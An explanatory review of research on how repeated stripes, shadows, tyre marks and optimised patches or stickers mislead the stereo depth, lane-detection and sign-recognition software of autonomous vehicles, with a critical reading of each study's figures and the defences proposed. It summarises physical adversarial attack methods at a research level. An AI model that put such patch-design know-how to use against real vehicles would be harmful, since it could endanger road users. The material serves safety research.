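This calculation does not show how often the software makes this error. For the error to occur, the bars of the shadow have to run roughly along the road, so that each row of the image crosses several of them. If they run straight across the road, each row is nearly uniform, and the software has too little to match. Road surfaces also have cracks, stains and patches that do not repeat and are visible in both the light and the dark bars.

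The bars of a pedestrian crossing are much wider. If there is one bar every metre, even the smallest error towards the car, a mismatch of one bar, makes a crossing 10 metres away appear only 2.3 metres away, with a disparity of 130 pixels. The plain asphalt on either side still has a disparity of 30. A program that favours similar distances for neighbouring points is likely to reject the false match, so a crossing is probably less of a risk than a railing.

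### Old remedies and a ghost in front of a fridge

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* lists repetitive patterns among the standard difficulties of stereo vision, alongside blank surfaces and points that only one camera can see. In 2011 Sabater, Almansa and Morel published a matching method that rejects striped regions. It compares a block of pixels with neighbouring blocks in the same image, and assigns the block no distance if it resembles one of them as closely as it resembles its proposed match in the other image.

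A milder remedy is to penalise large differences in distance between neighbouring pixels. Reliable matches around a small striped area then help correct the distances within it. This helps less with a fence that fills much of the view, because there is little around it to match. The background also shows between the bars, so the distance really does change at every bar, and a program that smooths the distances too much would miss the fence altogether.

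A third camera can help identify the correct distance in many cases. In the example, the original pair of cameras could place the railing at 7.5, 10 or 15 metres. If the third camera is 0.25 metres from the left camera, those two could place it at 7.1, 10 or 16.7 metres. Only the true distance of 10 metres fits both pairs. The car's movement provides a similar check, because successive frames show the railing from different places.

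Commercial stereo cameras can also make this error. In a post titled *wrong depth estimation cased by repetitive patterns*, on the forum of the camera maker Luxonis, a user reported that a stereo camera had placed the grilles of a fridge and a door much closer than they were. The false readings created "ghost obstacles" that could stop a robot. This is one user's report about indoor robots, and it gives no distances. But the grilles were everyday patterns, and the error was the kind of false positive that would make a car brake.

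### The University of Florida study

A group led by Sara Rampazzi has tested the effect on a car. The University of Florida announced the work on 22 September in *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). Rampazzi's group and two universities in Japan tested several sensors, conventional matching algorithms and neural networks, and found the same weakness in all of them. The researchers will present the study at the computer-security conference CCS. ACM SIGSAC's *ACM CCS 2026* (2026) lists the conference for 15 to 19 November in The Hague.

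In the driving test, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The autonomous car's perception system then placed part of that vehicle closer than it was. The announcement describes the error as large enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking, but it does not report whether the car braked, how far away the vehicle was or how often the pattern worked. It also does not name the cameras and algorithms.

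The vehicle was also a real obstacle. An error in measuring the distance to the vehicle in front may make a car brake too early or too hard, but that is different from detecting an object on an empty road. The same error with a shadow would be closer to a false detection, but the announcement does not describe a test with shadows.

Rampazzi said such errors "can also happen naturally", and the announcement gives stripes on a fence as an example. The geometry and the report of the two grilles both support her claim, but the announcement gives no figures for ordinary fences or streets. Researchers using a projector can choose the pattern's spacing, contrast and position, whereas many real fences are partly hidden by hedges or stand at angles that make errors less likely. The experiment is good evidence that a suitable pattern can mislead a car's stereo system, but it doesn't show how many roadside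 patterns are suitable.

#### The two defences

For conventional algorithms, the group modified the software to recognise a repeated pattern and avoid choosing a wrong distance. For neural networks, it altered the models so that they respond differently to such patterns. The researchers tested these defences in simulation and with a real vehicle at the university's test facility.

Rampazzi argued for correcting the cause instead of adding more striped pictures to the training data. The formula gives her argument some support. More data can help by teaching a network which of several distances is usually right for a fence, but the two images still fit all of those distances equally well. A network that relies on the usual distance will therefore misjudge a fence that is nearer or farther than usual.

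If the software recognises the pattern and can pick out the right distance from other clues, the car still has the distance it needs. If the software leaves a blank, as the 2011 method does, the car needs another source, such as lidar, for the distance to a fence or vehicle that may be in its path. The announcement does not report how often the defences removed a correct distance along with the false ones.

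### A printed patch that hardly worked until it had gaps

*DepthVanish*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, describes an attempt to make an object seem to disappear, a false negative, by pushing its measured distance towards infinity. Earlier researchers had misled stereo networks by laying a repeating pattern over the whole of both images, so Xing and colleagues expected repetition to have this effect. When they confined the pattern to a patch, it did very little.

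They digitally inserted the patches into stereo photographs of city traffic from the KITTI collection and measured the patches' distance with RAFT-Stereo, a network that repeatedly refines its estimate. They then left regular gaps between the repeats.

| Pattern | Reading for a patch at 7 m | Average readings at longer range |
|---|---|---|
| Plain repeats | 7.1 m | close to the true distance |
| Horizontal gaps | 7.2 m | about 24 m for a patch at 20 m |
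| Vertical gaps | 12.7 m | often about 30 m for a patch at 20 m |
| Gaps both ways | 14.1 m | over 40 m for a patch at 23 m |

Vertical gaps mattered far more than horizontal ones, as expected with side-by-side cameras, because only vertical gaps repeat along a row of the image. The size of the errors also suggests that the network's matches were off by one repeat. Later patches in the study were 1.26 metres wide, with five repeats across, or one about every 0.25 metres. KITTI's cameras are 0.54 metres apart. If the first patches had the same proportions, a slip of one repeat would make a patch 7 metres away appear to be at 7 × 0.54 ÷ (0.54 − 0.25), or about 13 metres. That lies between the two large errors in the table. At longer range the readings were still roughly one and a half to two times the true distance, much as the same slip would produce. So the gaps may simply have made the network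 take a neighbouring match that was already possible with plain repeats.

Xing and colleagues next used an optimisation procedure to design the texture and the gaps together. They tested the results on 40 KITTI image pairs and measured the share of the patch that each network placed much too far away. It was 97% for DeepPruner, 92% for STTR (a transformer) and 55% for PSMNet, an older network. Patches made with two earlier methods did not exceed about 8% on any of the five networks. When the researchers removed the part of the procedure that pushed the design towards pure black and white, the effect on RAFT-Stereo fell sharply. Crisp edges therefore seem to matter, and a railing against a bright sky has crisper edges than its shadow on asphalt.

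The researchers also printed the patches, mounted them on a white board and photographed them with a phone, moving it by hand between two positions 30 centimetres apart. The networks still overestimated the distance to the patches, but by less than in the computer tests. Xing and colleagues blamed the smaller effect on changes in the light and the imprecise photography. They then tried a commercial stereo camera, Intel's RealSense D435i, which took both pictures itself. The patches disturbed its distance readings too, including when the researchers turned the patches to different angles.

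### Why the two studies differ

The Florida announcement says that a small, well-placed pattern can be enough, but in *DepthVanish* a small patch of plain repeats was almost harmless. The simplest explanation is that the patterns, though both repeated, were different. A checkerboard has hard edges between light and dark in both directions, so it is closer to the gapped grid that worked than to the plain repeats that did not.

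Size may explain some of the difference. If a patch has five repeats and the software matches them one position off, one repeat at the end is left unmatched in each image. That is a fifth of the pattern's width, and a good program can use the mismatch to reject the error. With a fence of a hundred bars, only one bar in a hundred is left unmatched, and the ends of the fence may be outside the picture. Long fences would therefore be more troublesome than the patches of *DepthVanish*, but size can't be the whole explanation if small patterns worked in Florida.

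The surroundings may have helped in Florida as well. A photograph in the University of Florida announcement shows two researchers holding a large white board against the back of a car. If they projected the pattern onto that board, the board covered the lamps, number plate and lettering that would normally help software find the right match. *DepthVanish* inserted its patches into busy street scenes.

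The software is another possible reason. A conventional program that compares small blocks of the image covers only a few bars at a time, while a network can use a much wider area. Rampazzi's group reports the weakness in both kinds of software, so the wider view evidently does not always prevent the error. The two studies also looked for opposite errors, since the Florida vehicle seemed too near and the *DepthVanish* patches were meant to seem too far. This difference matters less because *DepthVanish* also records the average error in disparity regardless of direction, and for the patches made with earlier methods it was only about 1 to 5 pixels.

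A real railing looks more like the patch with vertical gaps than like plain repeats, which is a reason not to be reassured by the 7.1-metre result. But the gaps in a printed patch are at the same distance as the rest of it. The camera sees a garden or another street between the bars of a railing, and this background shifts between the two images by a different amount than the bars do. That difference may help the software measure the distance correctly, or it may add to the errors. Photographing a few hundred real railings with a stereo camera and checking each distance with a laser would answer the question better than testing another printed patch.

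### Other patterns designed to deceive stereo cameras

*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* describes tests closer to real driving. The researchers fitted a small ground vehicle with two cameras 0.3 metres apart and 1.8 metres above the ground, about the height of a typical SUV. They placed two patches side by side 10 metres ahead and drove towards them, stopping 2 metres away and collecting about 144 image pairs per test. They had made one patch by adjusting individual pixels and the other by choosing broad features of a pattern. The second patch combined repeated blocks with many hollow spaces and sharp edges, much the same features that mattered in *DepthVanish*, although the two projects found them by different methods. The vehicle had no lidar, so the researchers also calculated the reference distances from the images, which makes the measured errors less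 certain.

Textures can also cover a whole vehicle. Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2026), in *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-Scale*, designed textures to line up correctly in both cameras and blend the vehicle into the background of the distance map. An earlier version, *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025), describes a test with Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. When the car ahead had no texture of this kind, Apollo detected it, slowed down and began to change lanes. The researchers describe the outcome with the texture as a severe safety risk. They also found that a texture made for one stereo model could mislead others. These results are strong evidence about deliberate attacks, but the textures were optimised for the purpose and would not appear on a lorry by chance.

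### Cars with two cameras and cars with one

Only cars that match images from two cameras can make this error. Subaru is the best-known maker of such cars, and its EyeSight driver-assistance system has long relied on a stereo camera behind the windscreen. It is less clear whether robotaxis match images this way, because the number of cameras on a car does not show whether its software compares overlapping views. Waymo's and Zoox's cars also carry lidar, which measures distance without matching images.

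Software that estimates distance from a single image cannot mismatch bars between two images. It relies on what it has learned about the usual size and position of things, an approach *DepthVanish* describes as generally less robust than stereo. Zheng (2024), in *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation*, reports errors of more than 10 metres when model vehicles carried printed textures. Those textures were also optimised to mislead the software, so the result gives little indication of how a picket fence would affect it.

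Some misleading lines start in the camera itself. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) shows that streaks of light from a deliberately scratched lens can shift the distance estimated from a single image. The error also occurred in a commercial stereo camera when the researchers scratched only one of its two lenses. Software that removes glare reduced the shift but risked erasing real parts of the scene. General image enhancement sometimes increased the shift, and retraining the network stopped helping once the researchers redesigned the scratch. They suggest that an effective defence would probably have to inspect the lens.

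## Shadows, tyre marks and painted lines in driving tests

A striped pattern can send a car off course even if no software labels it as an object or misjudges its distance. It is enough for the lane-finding software to mistake a tyre mark, or a bright gap in the shadow of a railing, for the edge of the lane. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Beihang University in Beijing, tested how much such patterns disturb this software in still images, and whether vehicles that relied on it stayed on course. They ran the driving tests in a simulator and on small model vehicles. The patterns lowered the software's accuracy by a few percentage points in still images, but most of the driving runs failed.

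### The patterns

The researchers built 94 scenes in CARLA, a driving simulator based on a video-game engine, and drove a virtual camera through them. They added 14 kinds of misleading features, which they call environmental illusions, at five levels of severity. The test set, LanEvil++, contains 50,292 images. For each kind of illusion, it includes a drive without the illusion for comparison.

Eight of the 14 can create a false line on or beside the road. Fences, railings, overhead wires and lamp posts cast long shadows. Cracks, repair strips and tyre marks lie on the surface, and a guard rail can look like the edge of a lane. Railings produce especially convincing false markings because, at some sun angles, the light between the bars forms bright strips with the colour and shape of painted lines. With two parallel wires, software may mistake either their dark shadows or the lit strip between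 them for a line.

The other six mostly involve pedestrians, bicycles and other vehicles hiding the markings, or reflections from sunlight, street lamps and shiny vehicles dazzling the camera. They have little to do with stripes, but they count towards most of the study's main averages.

Zhang and colleagues used everyday patterns and did not search for the exact shadow that would mislead a particular network. They ranked the categories of pattern by how common they were in driving footage, by their role in British and American crash records, and by how often OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, had failed on them. They later used OpenPilot in a driving test, so the last criterion made a poor result in that test more likely.

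### Lane errors in still images

Zhang and colleagues trained seven lane detectors on 40,000 simulated images that contained none of the illusions. They measured accuracy as the share of points along the real lane lines that a detector placed within 20 pixels of the right position. Their camera had a 90-degree view and produced images 1,280 pixels wide, which gives a focal length of 640 pixels. Twenty pixels therefore cover about 30 centimetres at 10 metres from the camera, and about 60 centimetres at 20 metres.

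Four vision-language models also answered written questions about short clips from the same scenes. Two years earlier, *LanEvil* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had tested one of the lane detectors on 1,400 real photographs. The table gives the average fall in each score, in percentage points.

| Category | Lane accuracy, simulated images | Lane F1, simulated images | Lane accuracy, real photographs | Answers to questions |
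|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadows | 7.20 | 12.80 | 13.55 | 0.56 |
| Reflections | 6.95 | 13.39 | 12.84 | 2.85 |
| People and vehicles in the way | 2.96 | 7.20 | 8.61 | 3.26 |
| Road damage, tyre marks and guard rails | 2.59 | 3.92 | 7.48 | 1.16 |

Across all categories, the seven detectors lost an average of 5.27 points of accuracy on the simulated images. The loss was 2.51 points for the mildest illusions and 19.07 for the most severe, so a stark shadow is a much harder test than a faint one.

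Shadows, which the study describes as the most disruptive category, lowered accuracy the most, but reflections lowered the F1 score slightly more than shadows did. F1 combines the share of a detector's reported lines that are correct with the share of real lines that it finds. A line counts as correct if more than 85% of its points are correct.

F1 is also the more relevant score for stripes. Accuracy counts only the points on real lines, so an extra lane drawn along a tyre mark does not lower it. F1 falls when a detector reports a false line, but also when it misses a real one, so neither score measures how often a detector mistook a shadow for a marking. Counting the reported lines that lay on a shadow or a tyre mark would have measured this directly.

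Four of the seven detectors performed poorly even in scenes without illusions, with F1 scores below 54% and one as low as 32%. One of these four, LaneATT, scores about 97% on a standard set of motorway photographs when trained on similar ones. No carmaker would sell a system that detected lane lines as badly as these four did here. However, the other three detectors, which scored above 80% without illusions, lost between 13 and 16 points of F1 under shadows, so weak detectors do not explain the whole effect.

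The training matters more, because none of the seven lane-finding programs had been trained on the designed illusions, whereas a carmaker's training footage would include many railings and tyre marks. The results therefore show how such software performs on patterns it has not been trained on.

#### Real photographs

Real photographs are in some ways better evidence than simulations, and the losses in accuracy were larger with them. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues drove repeatedly along motorways and city streets in different weather and at different times of day, with a camera fixed to the car. They picked out 1,400 frames that covered the 14 kinds of illusion and compared them with normal frames. LaneATT, which they had trained on real motorway photographs, lost 13.55 points of accuracy under shadows, compared with 6.59 points for a smaller version of the same detector in simulation. The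 loss from road damage was also much larger than in simulation.

The researchers chose those frames because they contained an illusion, so the figures apply to a car that has met a marked shadow and do not measure how often that happens. If they also favoured striking examples, as is likely when people pick frames by hand, an ordinary shadow would do less harm than those in the chosen frames.

A small experiment combined pairs of illusions, with 100 images for each pair. GANet, one of the better detectors, lost 9.1 points when a scene had both a shadow and road damage. In the main test, it lost 9.58 points for shadows alone and 4.01 for road damage alone. The scenes differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the combined loss was well below the sum of the two separate losses. A skid mark in the shadow of a railing may be little harder for a detector than the shadow alone.

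#### Models that answer in words

Shadows hardly affected the vision-language models. The researchers had GPT-4o write questions about the clips, corrected them by hand, and used ChatGPT to grade the answers. Shadows lowered the average grade by 0.56 points, the smallest effect of any category, while people and vehicles in the way had the largest. (The text of the study puts that largest effect at 3.51 points, but its figures for the four models average 3.26.)

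Only one of the six question topics was lane lines and road edges, so this result doesn't show that the models could detect lanes well in striped light. The other topics included describing the scene, identifying objects and predicting what they would do. A barred shadow on the road doesn't change the right answer to whether a cyclist is about to cross. A pedestrian who blocks the view changes many more of the answers than a shadow does.

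### When the software steered

The driving tests were closed-loop, so the software's steering changed what the camera saw next. In simulation, Zhang and colleagues tested OpenPilot and LMDrive, a driving system built on a vision-language model. They chose eight of the 94 scenes, two from each category, and ran each five times. The virtual car, an Audi, started 5 to 10 metres before the illusion. The researchers counted a failure if the car moved more than 0.285 metres sideways within 2.5 seconds.

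In 2024, Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test on Baidu's Apollo software. They say Apollo stops when it encounters lane lines, so they counted stops instead of measuring sideways movement.

The tests with model vehicles used a table-top road that reproduced four of the simulated routes. Adjustable lamps cast the shadows, and textured patches imitated road damage. A JetBot, a small two-wheeled robot with one camera, used LaneATT to find the lane. A LIMO, which steers like a car, followed commands from a vision-language model. Each vehicle attempted each route ten times with illusions and ten times without.

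| System | Measure | Without illusions | With illusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPilot, simulated | Frames that met the failure criterion, road-damage scenes | none given | 92.31% |
| LMDrive, simulated | Failure rate, eight scenes | 11.25% | 77.5% |
| Apollo, simulated | Scenes in which it stopped | none given | 6 of 8 |
| JetBot, model road | Routes completed without a collision | 32 of 40 | 9 of 40 |
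| LIMO, model road | Routes completed without a collision | 23 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

Tyre marks led OpenPilot into a wall. LMDrive crashed at the roadside in a scene with the shadow of a railing. This is one of the few driving results for that familiar striped pattern. Both model vehicles did worse with the illusions than without them on every route, and the differences are far too large to be due to chance.

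### Why driving looks so much worse than still images

Shadows lowered a lane detector's accuracy by 7 points and a question-answering model's by less than one, but illusions ruined most of the drives. Some of this difference is real, and some comes from how the researchers set up the tests.

Driving is a chain of decisions, so small error rates add up. The JetBot moved at 0.2 metres per second and chose a direction every half second, so it made a new decision every 10 centimetres. On an imaginary two-metre route it would make 20 decisions. If each is right 98.9% of the time, and any mistake causes a crash, the robot finishes 80% of its runs, because 0.989 to the power of 20 is about 0.80. If the share of right decisions falls to 92.8%, which is about six more mistakes in every hundred decisions, it finishes only 22%. The JetBot's actual completion rates were almost exactly the same as these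 two figures.

One bad decision doesn't necessarily cause a crash, because the next can correct it. But a shadow doesn't move, so the next few frames may produce the same mistake. By then the vehicle has also turned, so its camera may have a view of the road that its training didn't cover.

The position of a false line also matters more in driving than in an accuracy score. Tyre marks, cracks and repairs did the least harm in the still images, yet they caused OpenPilot to fail in 92% of frames. The two tests used different networks and different numbers of scenes, which may fully explain the difference. Or a single dark line curving out of the lane may add few errors to a score based on real markings but give the car a complete path to follow. The bars of a fence's shadow may cause errors across more of the image without forming such a path.

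The tests also measured different systems. LMDrive was not among the four models that answered questions, so no network in the study was shown to both answer well and drive badly in the simulator. The LIMO came closest to such a case because its software included Dolphins, one of the four, but Dolphins was the weakest of them in clean scenes.

#### How strict the failure test was

A sideways movement of 0.285 metres can be harmless. In a 3.6-metre motorway lane, an Audi about 1.9 metres wide has roughly 0.85 metres on either side, so it could fail this test while staying well inside the lines. In a lane 2.5 metres wide, the same movement would put its wheels almost on the line. The simulated cars had a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, at which a car covers about 50 metres in 2.5 seconds. Over that distance, a heading error of a third of a degree is enough to fail the test.

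LMDrive failed 11.25% of the time with nothing misleading in the scene, so normal wandering evidently accounts for some failures. The researchers give no such comparison for OpenPilot, which makes the 92% figure much less informative. The crash into the wall is stronger evidence, because OpenPilot did not crash on the same road when there were no tyre marks.

The LMDrive percentages are hard to interpret. Eight scenes with five runs each make 40 runs, and 11.25% of 40 is 4.5, so the researchers must have counted something other than whole runs, perhaps frames. The difference between 11.25% and 77.5% is still large, but five runs through one simulated scene are not five independent tests. The result depends mainly on which eight scenes the researchers picked, and they do not explain their choice.

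Two of the eight scenes contained pedestrians, bicycles or other vehicles. A car that moves 30 centimetres away from a cyclist is driving well but would fail this test. Apollo stopped in six of the eight scenes. This would be the most direct evidence of needless braking in these studies, but some of the stops may have been correct responses to pedestrians.

The simulated car started only five metres from the tyre marks, which also made the task harder. A real car has usually followed its lane for some time before it reaches a shadow, and its software can use the earlier position of the lines to reject a sudden change. The simulated car had almost no earlier positions to use. It also had little time to recover, although the same is true of a real car that comes round a bend into striped light.

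#### How far the model vehicles resemble cars

Both model vehicles were unreliable even on a clear road. The LIMO completed only 23 of its 40 runs without illusions, and a system that already fails so often will fail under almost any disturbance. The JetBot's steering was very coarse: it went straight when the centre of the lane appeared in the middle fifth of the image and turned otherwise, so an error of a few pixels near the boundary could make it turn when it should have gone straight. A car's steering changes gradually, so a small error in the lane position normally produces a small correction.

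The researchers' explanation of the failures also weakens the link to stripes. They found that the illusions had partly hidden the real lane boundaries in the JetBot's crashes, so LaneATT put the centre of the lane in the wrong place. The LIMO's model received a weakened image of the lane and gave commands that sounded sensible but were wrong for the situation. In both explanations, shade obscured a real line, and neither vehicle is known to have followed the edge of a shadow as if it were a painted line.

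The researchers also attribute some of the JetBot's failures to reflections, although they describe only shadows and road damage on the model road. They do not give separate results for shadows and road damage, so the share of the crashes due to shadows is unknown.

The driving tests show that everyday patterns can change the behaviour of vision-based lane-following software, sometimes enough to cause a crash. To estimate a failure rate for commercial cars, researchers would need to test software that a carmaker uses on scenes drawn at random from real roads, with the car approaching each scene normally.

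### Retraining with the patches that misled the detector

Zhang and colleagues also developed a training method meant to make lane detectors less sensitive to such patterns. They first take the images on which a detector does worse than average and compute an attention map for each, showing how strongly each part of the image influenced the output. They then blur the map and mark the areas with high values. If one of these areas has little overlap with any real lane line, the detector was relying on something else, perhaps a crack or a strip of repair.

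They cut out a rectangle around that area and paste it into another training picture, in a place where the detector's attention is low. The correct lane positions for that picture stay the same, so the detector has to learn to find the real lines while the misleading patch is in view. An improved version from 2026 does the reverse with areas the detector had wrongly ignored, pasting them into places where its attention is high.

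The method raised the accuracy of two detectors, LaneATT and UFLD, by an average of 4.23 points under the illusions, compared with 3.76 for the 2024 version. More general techniques, such as blanking out random parts of the training pictures or changing their colours, raised it by an average of 1.24 points. Without retraining, the illusions had lowered LaneATT's accuracy by 5.32 points and UFLD's by 4.44, so the method seems to have recovered most of the loss.

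Some of that gain may have nothing to do with illusions. Extra variety in the training pictures can make a detector better at finding lanes anywhere. That is useful in a car, but a detector that improves equally on clear roads is no less sensitive to shadows than before. The results for the vision-language models suggest that this general improvement does happen. When the researchers combined the picture method with a tuned phrase in front of each question, the grades of two models rose by 3.82 points. The illusions had lowered their grades by only 2.38 and 1.39 points, so most of the improvement must have come from better answers in general.

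Adversarial training is the standard defence against patterns optimised to fool a vision system. It alters each training picture with the most damaging small changes that a search can find. In the 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues, this training lowered accuracy under the illusions by 1.45 points. A carmaker that protects its software against deliberate attacks therefore cannot assume that the software will also handle everyday patterns such as shadows and tyre marks.

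The researchers do not report a driving test with the retrained detectors. A modest fall in image accuracy went along with a large fall in completed routes, so recovering four points of accuracy might make a large difference on the road. They could easily have tested this by putting the retrained LaneATT back on the JetBot.

### Black lines taken for a barrier

The driving result closest to a stripe being mistaken for an object comes from an older paper, *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019). Boloor, He and colleagues painted black lines on a road in the CARLA simulator and had two end-to-end networks drive over them. One network had learned by imitating human drivers in the simulator, and the other by trial and error with rewards. Both relied on a single camera and controlled the steering, throttle and brakes. The researchers chose routes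 that the networks normally drove with few mistakes.

The researchers varied the position and angle of the lines and, for pairs, the gap between them. Some lines made the car leave its lane or crash, and pairs did more harm than single lines. Of the two networks, the imitation network was more robust. Right turns were by far the most dangerous, and driving straight was the safest. On a right turn, the most damaging pairs were angled between 90 and 115 degrees, a narrow part of the possible 180-degree range.

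The researchers point out that black lines resemble skid marks, but they partly optimised the lines' placement. In *Attacking vision-based perception in end-to-end autonomous driving models*, Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2020) extended the work with two lines at independent angles. Trying every combination would have taken about 45 days for each route, so they used results from earlier runs to predict which lines to try next.

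The percentages from that search depend heavily on what it aimed for, so they reveal little about ordinary roads. With the same network and the same straight road, the car entered the opposite lane in 1% of 600 runs when the search aimed for a large total steering angle in one direction, and in 77.3% when it aimed for the largest difference from the car's normal steering. On the right turn, the more effective search produced a collision in 95.2% of its runs.

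Boloor and colleagues also looked for lines that would send the car down the wrong road at a junction without causing a crash. They found some for five of the six combinations of intended and false routes, with success rates between 1.4% and 25.9%. No line they tried made the car turn left when it should have gone straight. The lines that worked gave the car a false direction to follow, so they were more like a misread lane marking than an obstacle.

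#### How strong the barrier explanation is

To find out why the lines worked, the researchers examined the imitation network with a technique called network deconvolution. The network has eight layers that extract features from the picture. They took the 200 strongest responses in the fifth layer and traced them back to the pixels that had caused them. They did this for three frames:

- On a right turn without painted lines, the strongest responses came mainly from the double yellow line in the road, and the network steered right (+0.58).
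- On the same turn with painted lines, they came from the painted lines, and the network steered left (−0.18).
- On a left turn without painted lines, they came from the kerb, and the network also steered left (−0.24).

The traced images for the painted lines and the kerb looked alike. Boloor and colleagues concluded that the network had mistaken the lines for a kerb or barrier and steered away to avoid hitting it.

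The car turned correctly when the lines were absent, which is strong evidence that they caused the wrong turn. The evidence that the network took them for a barrier is much weaker, because it rests on one frame for each situation and a resemblance judged by eye. That frame may not be representative of all the others in which painted lines misled the car. The researchers argue that one frame is enough because the network considers only the current picture, but this only means that earlier frames cannot affect the decision.

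An end-to-end network also has no category for barriers, and a kerb is both a raised object and the edge of the road. If a network had learned to steer left when a strong line crossed the right side of the image, it would respond in the same way to a kerb, a barrier or a painted line. The researchers' wording leaves this uncertain, since they "speculate" that the network sees a kerb and then describe the third frame as confirmation.

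Braking would help to separate the two explanations, because a driver who sees a barrier ahead normally slows down. The researchers recorded the brake commands but did not compare them across the three frames. In one successful case on a left turn, the painted lines made the car speed up, which does not fit the idea that the network saw an obstacle. A better test would replace the painted lines with a real barrier, use a numerical measure of similarity to compare the network's responses to the two over several hundred frames, and check whether it braked for both. Until someone does that, the safest reading is that the network took the lines for some kind of boundary.

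These networks are also far simpler than the software in a current car. They used one camera, with the simulator's lidar and depth sensors switched off, and made each decision independently of the previous one.

### Tests on full-size cars

*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by Tencent Keen Security Lab, describes a test in which stickers on the road led a Tesla into the lane for oncoming traffic. According to McLellan's *Driving Dangerously* (2019), the car was a Model S 75 and the false lane consisted of only three small marks. Business Insider reports that the researchers meant them to imitate the striping where lanes merge. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, detected the marks as a lane line that bent sharply to the left and steered along it, when it should have gone straight on.

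The researchers had first tried the opposite, making a real line invisible to the car, and succeeded only after changing the markings extensively. Leftlane News' *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course* links the two results. Tesla had apparently trained the system on many worn and broken lines, so it could recognise a lane from fragments, but this also made it more likely to accept three fragments that were not a lane. This is the usual trade-off between false negatives and false positives. Everyday patterns are therefore a concern, because a row of tar patches or a broken strip of sealant also consists of fragments.

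However, the researchers chose where to put the marks, and the test does not show how often accidental ones line up this way. Three patches in a random position would usually not form a plausible lane line, or would conflict with clearer lines on both sides of the lane.

Tesla replied that the test was "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should be ready to do so, though Elon Musk called the research "solid work", according to the South China Morning Post. Tesla's argument was reasonable for a system that requires an attentive driver, but it does not apply to the robotaxis that the company now runs without one. Those cars use much newer software than the Model S did, so the 2019 result is not evidence that three stickers would mislead them.

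The Tencent researchers suggested that a car should ignore any lane that leads into oncoming traffic, even if its vision software detects that lane with high confidence. A stored map or the direction of other vehicles could identify such lanes, so the software would not need to get better at recognising lines. The check would work equally well for a tyre mark that crosses the centre line, but not for one that leads towards the verge, because following it would not take the car into an oncoming lane.

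In 2024, Zhang and colleagues drove a full-size car, the only one in their studies, through a real striped or lined shadow of the kind they had simulated. Its assistance mode was on, and it steered noticeably off course. The car was not yet on sale, and a confidentiality agreement prevented them from naming it or giving details. They published a video but did not report how many times they tried or how far the car veered. This kind of test is the most relevant to everyday stripes, but a single poorly documented drive shows only that the error can happen.

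## From a mistaken image to a braking car

A wrong label from one network can affect braking only if the tracking, sensor fusion and planning software all fail to filter it out. *SoK* (2022), a survey of security research on driving software, found that only 25.4% of studies tested how an error affected the whole system. For camera-based object detection, the share was 7.4%. The best-known results therefore concern single components of the driving system, and many involve stop signs.

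### The sticker dispute

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign and filmed it with a phone while driving towards it at up to 20 mph. A classifier labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45" in 84.8% of the sampled frames (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, 2017). The stickers resembled graffiti, but a search procedure had optimised their pattern.

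Fooling the classifier in this test was easier than fooling a car on the road would be. The researchers built the classifier themselves, it could recognize only 17 kinds of sign, and they cut the sign out of each frame by hand. With less exact cropping, the share of "Speed Limit 45" labels fell to 70%, although 90% of the labels were still wrong. In photographs from fixed positions, the classifier's confidence in the false speed limit was between 37% and 79%, well below the 99% that the yellow and black bars received in 2014. A car that accepted only high-confidence labels would have rejected the speed limit, but it would also have missed the stop sign.

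A car also has to find a sign before it can read it. Lu and colleagues tested that step in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) by running the sticker group's pictures and videos through two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN. Both detected all the altered signs.

However, nobody had designed those stickers to mislead detectors, which are harder to fool. YOLO v2 divides a picture into 361 squares and proposes five boxes for each, so a pattern that hides a sign has to keep the score low in all 1,805 boxes. The sign also moves from square to square as the car approaches. The sticker group accounted for this in its December reply, *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017). This time YOLO detected the sign only when the camera was close to it, probably too late for a car to brake.

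In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) tested two detectors on altered stop signs. Outdoors, YOLO v2 missed the sign in 63.5% of frames when it had stickers on it and in 72.5% when a printed poster covered it. Faster R-CNN missed the poster-covered sign in 40.2% of frames, although the researchers had designed the poster for YOLO. They also reported early results with stickers that made a detector find a stop sign where there was none.

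Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, produced an error that could more easily cause a needless stop. They printed a stop sign that Faster R-CNN labelled as a person, with a success rate of 87% in indoor photographs. They chose "person" partly because a person and a stop sign are relatively similar in size and shape. Some labels, such as "truck", did not work when the object took up too little of the picture. A patch of striped shadow would probably also need roughly the right size and outline before a detector gave it a particular label.

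Both sides of the dispute were right about what they had tested. The result of Lu and colleagues is more relevant to everyday patterns, because a pattern tuned to one network had little effect on two others, and a railing's shadow is not tuned to any network. But the 40.2% for Faster R-CNN calls for some caution, since it shows that a pattern designed for one detector can also work on another, as some of the 2014 pictures did with classifiers.

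### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on the sign recognition of a commercial car. Success with one car is weak evidence about others, so Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four borrowed or rented models from 2023 and 2024 for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They don't identify the four but say they are among these five: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

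The researchers reproduced three published methods of hiding a sign, including the one behind the 2017 stickers. Because they had no access to the cars' software, they designed the patterns using public neural networks and relied on them working on the cars too. They set up stop signs and 25 mph signs on the roof of a car park and drove past at 5 mph, three times for each combination of car, sign and pattern.

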